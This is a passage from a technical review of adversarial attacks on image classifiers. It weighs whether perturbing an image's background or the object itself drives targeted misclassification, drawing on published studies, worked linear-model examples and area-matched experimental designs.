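On VGG-16, changing one background pixel still produced the intended class in 8.82 per cent of attempts. The network's average confidence in these successes was 58.40 per cent, almost the same as the 59.94 per cent for successful attacks on object pixels.

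#### Whether area could explain the gap

The researchers report no area-matched control, and the interpretation depends heavily on the average size of the objects. Suppose the object covers 75 per cent of every picture, and every vulnerable picture has two or three pixels where an attack succeeds, scattered at random. If half of these pictures have two such pixels and half have three, the object contains at least one in 96 per cent of them and the background in 51 per cent. Confining the attack to the object would then cut success by 4 per cent, and confining it to the background would cut it by 49 per cent. These figures are close to the published averages, although a pixel on the object is no more likely to be vulnerable than one in the background.

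Objects in CIFAR-10 tend to fill much of the frame, so this explanation plausibly accounts for at least part of the gap. If the objects covered only half of each picture, it would imply equal results for the two regions and could not explain the gap. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* reports that the foreground typically covers 50 to 60 per cent of an image, though its masks are partly based on predictions of where people look. If the figure were similar here, most of the gap would reflect a real difference between object and background.

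The researchers also ran the untargeted attack on 420 ImageNet images for each of three other networks, using masks from a salient-object detector and checking the masks by hand. The average relative falls were 5.86 per cent on the object and 58.04 per cent in the background. The pattern is the same, but these averages are based on few successes. On ResNet-50, the success rates correspond to 15 images for the whole picture, 13 for the object and 4 for the background. The researchers ran no targeted attacks on ImageNet.

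#### More than one pixel

When the attack could change more pixels, confining it to the object cost more. The table gives the average relative falls for targeted attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the published success rates:

| Pixels changed | Relative fall, object only | Relative fall, background only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 55.2% |

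One possible reason is that larger attacks combine pixels from both regions, so the background becomes more useful as the attack grows. If so, a perturbation of the whole image might use the background more than one would expect from the one-pixel figures.

But the search itself may be responsible. A five-pixel attack can do anything a three-pixel attack can, so it should never succeed less often. Yet on VGG-16, going from three pixels to five lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on the object from 61.24 to 60.64 per cent, and of untargeted attacks on the background from 51.40 to 48.20 per cent. The search evidently missed some attacks that would have worked. Confining the attack to one region also made the search less efficient, because any pixel it proposed outside that region had no effect.

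### Leaving the object untouched

*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) shows that a gradient attack can succeed without changing the object. The researchers used a small network to draw a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran PGD on Inception-v3, allowing no changes inside the box. On average, the attack changed 49.1 per cent of the pixels, and Inception-v3's confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to about 0.0002. The correct class was outside its top ten predictions for all nine attacked images.

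One of the nine cases adds no evidence, because Inception-v3 classified a kite as an umbrella before the attack and ranked "kite" outside its top ten. In the other eight, its first guess before the attack was correct. The attack worked even where little background was available. For example, changing 15.5 per cent of the pixels around a hammer made the network output "hand blower".

This attack was untargeted, so it shows only that changes to the background could stop the classifier from predicting the correct class. Some of the new labels were close to the old one (a tarantula became a wolf spider) and others were not (a snail became a bakery). The paper does not give the limit on each pixel's change for this experiment, and it does not compare the result with an attack on the object or on the whole picture.

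The paper's tests on small images do include an attack on the whole image. They count everything outside the middle of the image as background and allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3, which is 30% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Loss, clean | Loss, whole picture attacked | Loss, only the outer pixels attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.04 | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 54.00 | 2.96 |

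On MNIST, attacking only the outer pixels reduced accuracy from 99.19 to 0.08 per cent and was almost as effective as attacking the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the outer-pixel attack raised the loss far less than the full attack did, and the network still classified 59.26 per cent of the images correctly. The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to images such as dogs on grass, because the black area around an MNIST digit is part of the digit's shape. This result is consistent with the one-pixel study's finding that changes outside the object can work but are less effective than changes allowed anywhere in the image. Neither dataset was tested with an attack confined to the middle, so the effect of the size of the attacked area is unknown here too.

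The joint inpainting attack in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* comes closer to a targeted version of this test, because it restored the subject after every step. With a carrier from another class, the inpainting attack reached the target class far less often than the compositing attack, which could change the subject. The two attacks also build the background differently, so protecting the subject may not explain the whole difference.

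### Concentrating the perturbation where the classifier responds

Jalwana and colleagues took the opposite approach in *CAMERAS* and steered a targeted attack towards the parts of the image that supported the original prediction. They used PGD on ResNet-50, with the least likely class as the target, and minimised

J(x + p, t) + β · ‖p ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂

where J is the loss for target class t, p is the perturbation, and Ψ is their saliency map of the image, scaled from 0 to 1. Where Ψ is 1, the perturbation costs nothing. Where Ψ is 0, it costs the full amount, which they weighted heavily by setting β to 50.

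Over the whole ImageNet validation set, this reduced the size of the perturbation by an average of 56.5 per cent, while the reported "fooling confidence" stayed at 99.99 per cent. If size means the L2 norm, the smaller perturbation has 0.435², or about 19 per cent, of the original energy, the same as if an even perturbation were kept on only 19 per cent of the picture. So ordinary PGD seems to put much of its energy in places where the attack would work without it.

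The experiment doesn't show that the unneeded part is the background, for three reasons. The penalty discourages changes outside the salient region but doesn't forbid them. The map shows what supports the network's original prediction, which may include some background. And ordinary PGD doesn't penalize the perturbation's length, so adding a penalty could shrink the perturbation regardless of which region the penalty targets. Repeating the attack with a shuffled map, as Shirian and Vadaei did with their reward, would measure that last effect.

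Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, also tightly restrict what the attack may change, and report that it remains effective. According to *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, they found that perturbing the object region was more effective than perturbing the background. That supports the one-pixel result, but the summary gives no success rates or areas, so we can't tell from it how large the difference is.

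### A design with area-matched controls

An invented experiment shows what the published studies leave out. Suppose researchers attack 1,000 photographs, each with a background that covers 70 per cent of the area, and assign every photograph a random target class. They run five attacks on each one, with the same cap on every pixel and the same number of steps:

| Pixels the attack may change | Share of the area | Successes out of 1,000 |
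|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 900 |
| Background only | 70% | 420 |
| Random region | 70% | 700 |
| Object only | 30% | 610 |
| Random region | 30% | 380 |

The background-only attack reaches the target class in 420 photographs without changing any of the object's pixels. Changing the background is therefore sufficient in those photographs, regardless of the results in the other rows. This establishes that attacks on this network can work through the background.

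But 420 successes is low for a region of that size. Attacking a random 70 per cent of the picture succeeds 700 times, so attacking the background succeeds only 60 per cent as often. Attacking the object succeeds 610 times, which is 1.6 times the 380 successes for a random region of equal size. Attacking the background alone is therefore enough in many photographs, but it is less effective per pixel than attacking the object. Reporting only the 420 successes could make the background seem important. The gap between 610 and 420 also understates the object's advantage if reported alone, because the object is less than half the size of the background.

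The totals also limit how much the successes can overlap. A perturbation confined to one region is also a permitted attack on the whole picture, so the confined successes should all be among the 900, given a good enough search. Since 420 and 610 add up to 1,030, at least 130 photographs must be open to attack through either region alone. If all 420 are among the 610, then 290 photographs need changes in both regions. Recording the results for each photograph would give the actual numbers.

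A random control region made of scattered single pixels differs from the real background in shape as well as location. The pixels spread over nearly all of the dog and the grass, while the background is one connected area around the dog. A better control uses the background mask of another photograph whose background is the same size, or shifts the photograph's own mask sideways so that it wraps around the edge. Averaging over several such regions keeps one lucky placement from determining the result.

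Even the full table does not show what the 900 successful whole-image attacks relied on. The way to test this is to restore the clean background, the clean object, and matched random regions separately in each of those attacked images, and count how many images are no longer classified as the target class after each restoration. None of the studies above does this for small targeted perturbations with an object mask.

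### How the budget changes the comparison

The invented experiment uses an L-infinity budget, so an attack confined to the object, which covers 30 per cent of the picture, can use only 30 per cent of the energy available to an attack on the whole picture. With an L2 budget, a confined attack can put all the available energy into its region, which favours small regions. An attack on the object then has 3.3 times as much energy per pixel as an even attack on the whole picture, while an attack on the background has only 1.4 times as much.

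A linear model shows the size of the effect. Suppose an image has 100 numbers, with 70 in the grass and 30 on the dog. Each grass number has a weight of 1 in the airliner's lead, and each dog number has a weight of 3. The largest possible push from a region is proportional to the sum of its weights under an L-infinity budget, and to the square root of the sum of its squared weights under an L2 budget.

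| Region attacked | Push under L-infinity, as a share of the full attack | Push under L2, as a share of the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grass (70%) | 44% | 45% |
| Random 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Dog (30%) | 56% | 89% |
| Random 30% | 30% | 55% |

Both columns use the same classifier. Under L-infinity, attacking the dog succeeds moderately more often than attacking the grass. Under L2, it succeeds about twice as often as attacking the grass, and nearly as often as attacking the whole image. Attacks on random regions also succeed more often with the L2 budget, so a success rate is best compared with the matching control under the same budget. The L2 shares for the two regions add up to more than 100 per cent because each confined attack gets the whole budget.

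The one-pixel attack uses a third kind of budget, a limit on the number of pixels changed. The limit is one pixel whichever region is attacked, so a larger region only offers more pixels to choose from.

Some attacks give the two regions different budgets. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* allowed perturbations with an L2 length of 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background, which permits 100 times as much energy in the background. Under this attack, the accuracy of a network trained to resist ordinary L2 attacks of length 2 fell below 10 per cent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks were untargeted. The result shows that a large background perturbation combined with a small foreground one can defeat such a network, but not that the background is the more effective place to attack, because the object never had the larger budget.

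Giving the object the same large budget would not always be a fair test either. In the paper's example, a photograph of bears, perturbing the background with a cap of 40/255 leaves the bears easy to recognise, but perturbing the bears with the same cap makes the picture more ambiguous to a person. Comparing regions is therefore only meaningful at budgets small enough that people still recognise the object when the attack falls entirely on it.

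## Whether the classifier's own use of backgrounds explains the attack

Changing only the background can make a classifier output a wrong class, although changing the object usually works better. One proposed explanation is that classifiers learn background cues for each class, such as blue sky for "airliner", and that a targeted attack supplies the target class's cues. This explanation requires that the classifier use backgrounds on ordinary images, and that a perturbed grass background trigger the same internal features as real sky would. The evidence for the first condition is much better than the evidence for the second.

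### How much classifiers use backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 to separate the effects of object and background. The dataset groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They made several variants by removing objects or pasting them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the original photographs and the other on objects with random backgrounds.

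| Test images | Object | Background | Trained on original photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | Always from the next class on the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
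| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The first network classified 40.5 per cent of the images correctly with the object completely covered, so it had learned background cues. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 42 to 49 per cent of the original photographs correctly. Part of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which indicates how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 per cent on backgrounds without objects.

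Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 20.2 points for the first network. The gap between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand is 32.4 points, but 12.2 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which probably account for some of that loss. Their estimate that this network needs the background to classify about 35 per cent of images correctly has the same problem, because it also compares the original photographs with Mixed-Rand.

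Networks trained on full ImageNet relied on backgrounds less, with gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for networks trained on a larger version of the nine-class dataset. For ResNet-50, the gap was 6.0 points with full ImageNet training and 14.3 with nine-class training. Most of the attack studies covered so far used networks trained on full ImageNet, so the smaller gaps are more relevant to them. More accurate networks also tended to have smaller gaps, so these 2020 figures may overstate how much newer classifiers rely on backgrounds.

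### Replacing a background and perturbing it

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5 per cent of objects they found a natural background that made the classifier output the background's class. The part of this test closest to a targeted attack used backgrounds from insect photographs. The most effective one made a ResNet-50 output "insect" for 52 per cent of the objects that were not insects. For 66.55 per cent of them, at least one insect background did so.

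These results show that a natural background can be enough to make a classifier predict a chosen class, even when the picture contains a different object. But replacing a background or painting over it changes the pixels far more than an ordinary attack does. It also removes the grass, which may have been evidence for "dog".

A network's response to a new background doesn't show how it will respond to a small perturbation in the background. In a linear model, for example, replacing grass with sky can leave the output almost unchanged because the effects of positive and negative weights can cancel. A sign attack changes each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the effects add up.

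Take a background of 100 numbers, each equal to 0.3 for grass and 0.8 for sky, and an attack that can change each by 0.06:

| Network | Weights in the airliner logit | Gain from replacing grass with sky | Gain from attacking the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 weights of 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 55 weights of 1 and 45 of −1 | 5 | 6 |

Networks A and B treat sky as equally strong evidence for "airliner", but an attack on the grass is ten times as effective against B as against A. Most of the attack's effect on B comes from a pattern of small increases and decreases in pixel values that looks nothing like sky.

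A researcher could test whether an attack imitates a natural background by photographing the same dog against sky, or pasting it there, and comparing the network's activations with those for the dog on perturbed grass. If the same features account for most of the rise in the airliner logit in both cases, the attack is supplying the background cue the network learned. In the airliner-to-seashore attack described earlier, a feature for blue responded to both the clean and the attacked image. That is consistent with this explanation, but it is only one example.

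### Adding noise to the object or the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) measured background use without replacing any part of the image. The team created RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn object masks. They added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background at seven strengths, repeated this ten times per image, and recorded the accuracy.

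Their score is the relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background does.

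Suppose a network scores 80 per cent with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object. The average is 70 per cent, so its RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A second network that scores 80 per cent with a noisy background and 74 per cent with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.06/0.46, or 0.13. Background noise affects both networks equally, so a lower RFS does not necessarily mean that a network is more sensitive to the background in absolute terms.

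On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. But adversarially trained ResNets, which had learned from attacked images, had much lower RFS scores than ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey, which suggests that the low scores reflect greater use of the background. Moayeri and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability.

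Sensitivity to the background also depended on the class. For photographs of ships, several networks were often more sensitive to the background than to the object, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted water and coasts in some of these photographs. However, the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and objects was similar for all the networks despite the large differences in RFS, so the heatmaps alone would not have shown the effect of adversarial training.

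Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. In network B, random changes to the 100 numbers would mostly cancel out, whereas in an attack every change shifts the output in the same direction. An attack therefore typically has ten times the effect of noise with changes of the same size. RFS shows which region matters more under random noise, but an attacker might find a different region more useful.

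### Adversarial training can increase background use

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) followed this up with 20 adversarially trained networks in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They used two sizes of ResNet, trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks with five budgets each, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same sizes.

On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger accuracy gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten L-infinity-trained networks did. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9 per cent for an L2-trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 5, and by 9.7 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50.

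They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In 95 per cent of the training images, the background matches the bird. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L-infinity-trained ones lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background didn't match.

#### Why a defence might favour background cues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain the result with a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" features, which only correlate with it. They show that adversarial training minimises

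L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where θ is the list of weights, σ² is the average squared error without an attack, ε is the attack budget, and c₁ and c₂ are constants (about 0.80 and 0.36). The term ‖θ‖_q measures how far an attack can move the prediction. For an L2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an L-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose there is one object feature and one background feature, and they nearly always have the same value. A linear model that puts a weight of 1 on the object feature will make almost the same predictions as one that puts 0.5 on each. But the second model is harder to attack because it also uses the background. An L2 attack with budget ε can move the first model's prediction by ε, and the second's by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) · ε, or about 0.71ε.

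An L-infinity attack moves both predictions by ε, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 1 in both cases. The background helps against this attack only if its feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone gives almost the same predictions, and the attack can move them by only ε/3. This is consistent with the weaker and less regular effect of L-infinity training on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds.

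The same example shows that a network can be less vulnerable to attack even when the attack relies more on the background. The best L2 attack on the model that uses only the object puts all its energy on the object. If the model uses both features equally, the best attack has a 29 per cent smaller total effect but puts half its energy in the background. Adversarial training could therefore make attacks less successful overall while making the successful ones rely more on the background.

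In an experiment with CIFAR-10, adding a spurious cue also made networks harder to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi slightly increased the red values in most images from five classes and the green values in most images from the other five. The stronger the link between colour and class, the higher the network's accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. The tint covered the whole image, so the experiment is about spurious cues in general, not backgrounds specifically.

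These results rule out the simplest explanation, that greater use of backgrounds always makes a network easier to attack, but attacks may still exploit background cues where they exist. If so, the background should contribute a larger share of an attack's effect on L2-trained networks than on ordinary ones. Running the same region-confined targeted attacks on both kinds of network would test this.

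### Robust networks and maps of object parts

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) seems to give the opposite account of adversarial training. It compares integrated gradients maps from ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet-121. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's map also highlighted feather texture and patches of background.

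Awad and colleagues used these maps to explain why attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer well. Their attacks reduced the average accuracy of adversarially trained victims to 13.16 per cent with adversarially trained surrogates and to 48.09 per cent with ordinary ones. They suggest that adversarially trained networks share features for object parts, so an attack that disrupts those features in one network also works on others. If they are right, the part of an attack that transfers may lie mainly on the object. But they didn't restrict the attacks to one region, and the attacks were untargeted, so disrupting the evidence for the correct class, such as "ostrich", was enough to succeed.

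Their findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to:

- **Type of training:** Awad and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of only 2/255. The increase in background use was much clearer for L2 training.
- **Type of evidence:** They show representative maps and do not measure the background share with object masks. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results come from changing backgrounds and measuring accuracy across whole datasets.
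- **Choice of baseline:** Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from a baseline, here a black image. A black background therefore gets no attribution, even if the network uses it.
- **What "object parts" excludes:** A network could switch from feather texture to the shape of the neck and legs while also making more use of the savannah behind them.

The larger studies of background use tested ResNets, and other networks might also respond differently to adversarial training. Even so, the maps of an ostrich are weaker evidence than accuracy losses across thousands of images.

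### Features that respond to the surroundings

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for background cues inside a network. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 2,048 features in its penultimate layer. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they ranked the features by their average contribution to the class logit (average activation times weight). They showed crowd workers images that strongly activated the top five features.

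The workers labeled a feature "core" if it responded to the main object and "spurious" if it responded to the background or a separate object. They judged 160 of the 1,160 combinations of class and feature to be spurious, and these covered 93 classes. A spurious feature may respond to something inside the object mask. For example, the spurious feature for "plate" responded to food, which may lie inside the outline of the plate.

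Singla and Feizi used the features' activation maps as soft masks and added noise to the marked regions. For "drake", a male duck, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of the clean images correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as water cut its accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the head cut it by less than 5. Across all the classes they tested, noise on core and spurious regions reduced accuracy by similar amounts in each of four ordinary networks. However, the two tests used partly different images, which makes their averages harder to compare.

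Learned background cues are therefore strong for some classes and weak for others, so the explanation may apply to some target classes more than others. "Drake" would be a good target to test. A researcher could check whether an attack on a photograph of a dog on grass raises the drake logit through the water features, then restore the clean grass to see how much of that rise depends on the background perturbation.

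### Training networks to use the background less

If background cues make attacks possible, training a network to ignore them should make it harder to attack. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, tried this by changing how the network combines evidence from different locations. An ordinary ResNet averages the evidence for a class over the whole grid. Their method averages only the k highest values:

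Top-GAP = (1/k) · (sum of the k highest values in the class's map)

They also used finer maps, and penalised the network during training for large values anywhere in them.

To test background use, they attacked photographs of birds with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel value in either the bird or the background by 1 step out of 255. Their "attack distance" is the error rate with the bird attacked minus the error rate with the background attacked. They also tested the networks on Waterbirds.

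| Network | Attack distance, ordinary | Attack distance, Top-GAP | Waterbirds accuracy, ordinary | Waterbirds accuracy, Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.6 points | 6.4 points | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.2 points | 6.5 points | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 7.8 points | 13.2 points | 72.2% | 73.7% |

Attacking the bird worked better than attacking the background in every case, even for the ordinary networks. Top-GAP widened the difference, but the attack distance alone doesn't show why. For example, if the error rates are 40 per cent for attacks on the bird and 38 per cent for attacks on the background, the distance is 2 points. It rises to 6 if the background figure falls to 34 or the bird figure rises to 44, but in the second case the background is as vulnerable as before. The measure also doesn't correct for the areas of the two regions.

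Top-GAP raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 51.7 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack on the whole image, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 31.3 per cent with 50 steps, so the shorter attack had missed many perturbations that fool the classifier. Accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, rose from zero to 34.3 per cent, so the gain probably does not come only from making gradients harder to follow.

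Classifiers trained with Top-GAP used the background less and resisted attack better, whereas those given L2 adversarial training used the background more and also resisted attack better. Something other than background use must therefore affect vulnerability in at least one of these cases. Top-GAP also changed the network's structure and training loss, and either change could have made the network harder to attack for reasons unrelated to the background. Nieradzik and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the best result, which may exaggerate the gains.

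In 2025, Wang, Uddin and colleagues, in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, changed the training images instead. They used Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 to mask images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, then retrained a smaller network on the results. They compared three kinds of mask:

- A binary mask sets pixels to black where the heat is below 80 per cent of its average.
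- A blurred mask replaces the less important areas with a blurred copy of the image.
- A difference mask darkens areas that the smaller network's map highlights more strongly than the ResNet-50's map does.

They report that all three masks improved accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, and that the binary and difference masks did so consistently across attack strengths. The blurred mask gave the largest improvement under PGD, especially against stronger attacks.

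The masks follow the heatmap instead of the object's outline, so they can keep background that ResNet-50 uses and remove parts of the object that it doesn't. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that removing background cues helped. Retraining on images with randomly placed masks of the same size would show whether the location of the mask matters.

Both defence studies measured how often the network kept the correct class under attack. Neither result shows how often an attack reaches a chosen class such as "airliner", so the same defence might affect a targeted attack differently.

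The two ImageNet-9 networks in the first table would allow a more direct test. They have the same architecture and number of training images, but only one learned to rely on backgrounds. A researcher could run two targeted attacks on each network with the same budget, one changing only the background and the other only the object. If learned background cues explain the attacks, the background attack should succeed much less often on the network trained with random backgrounds, while the object attack's success rate should differ less between the two networks.
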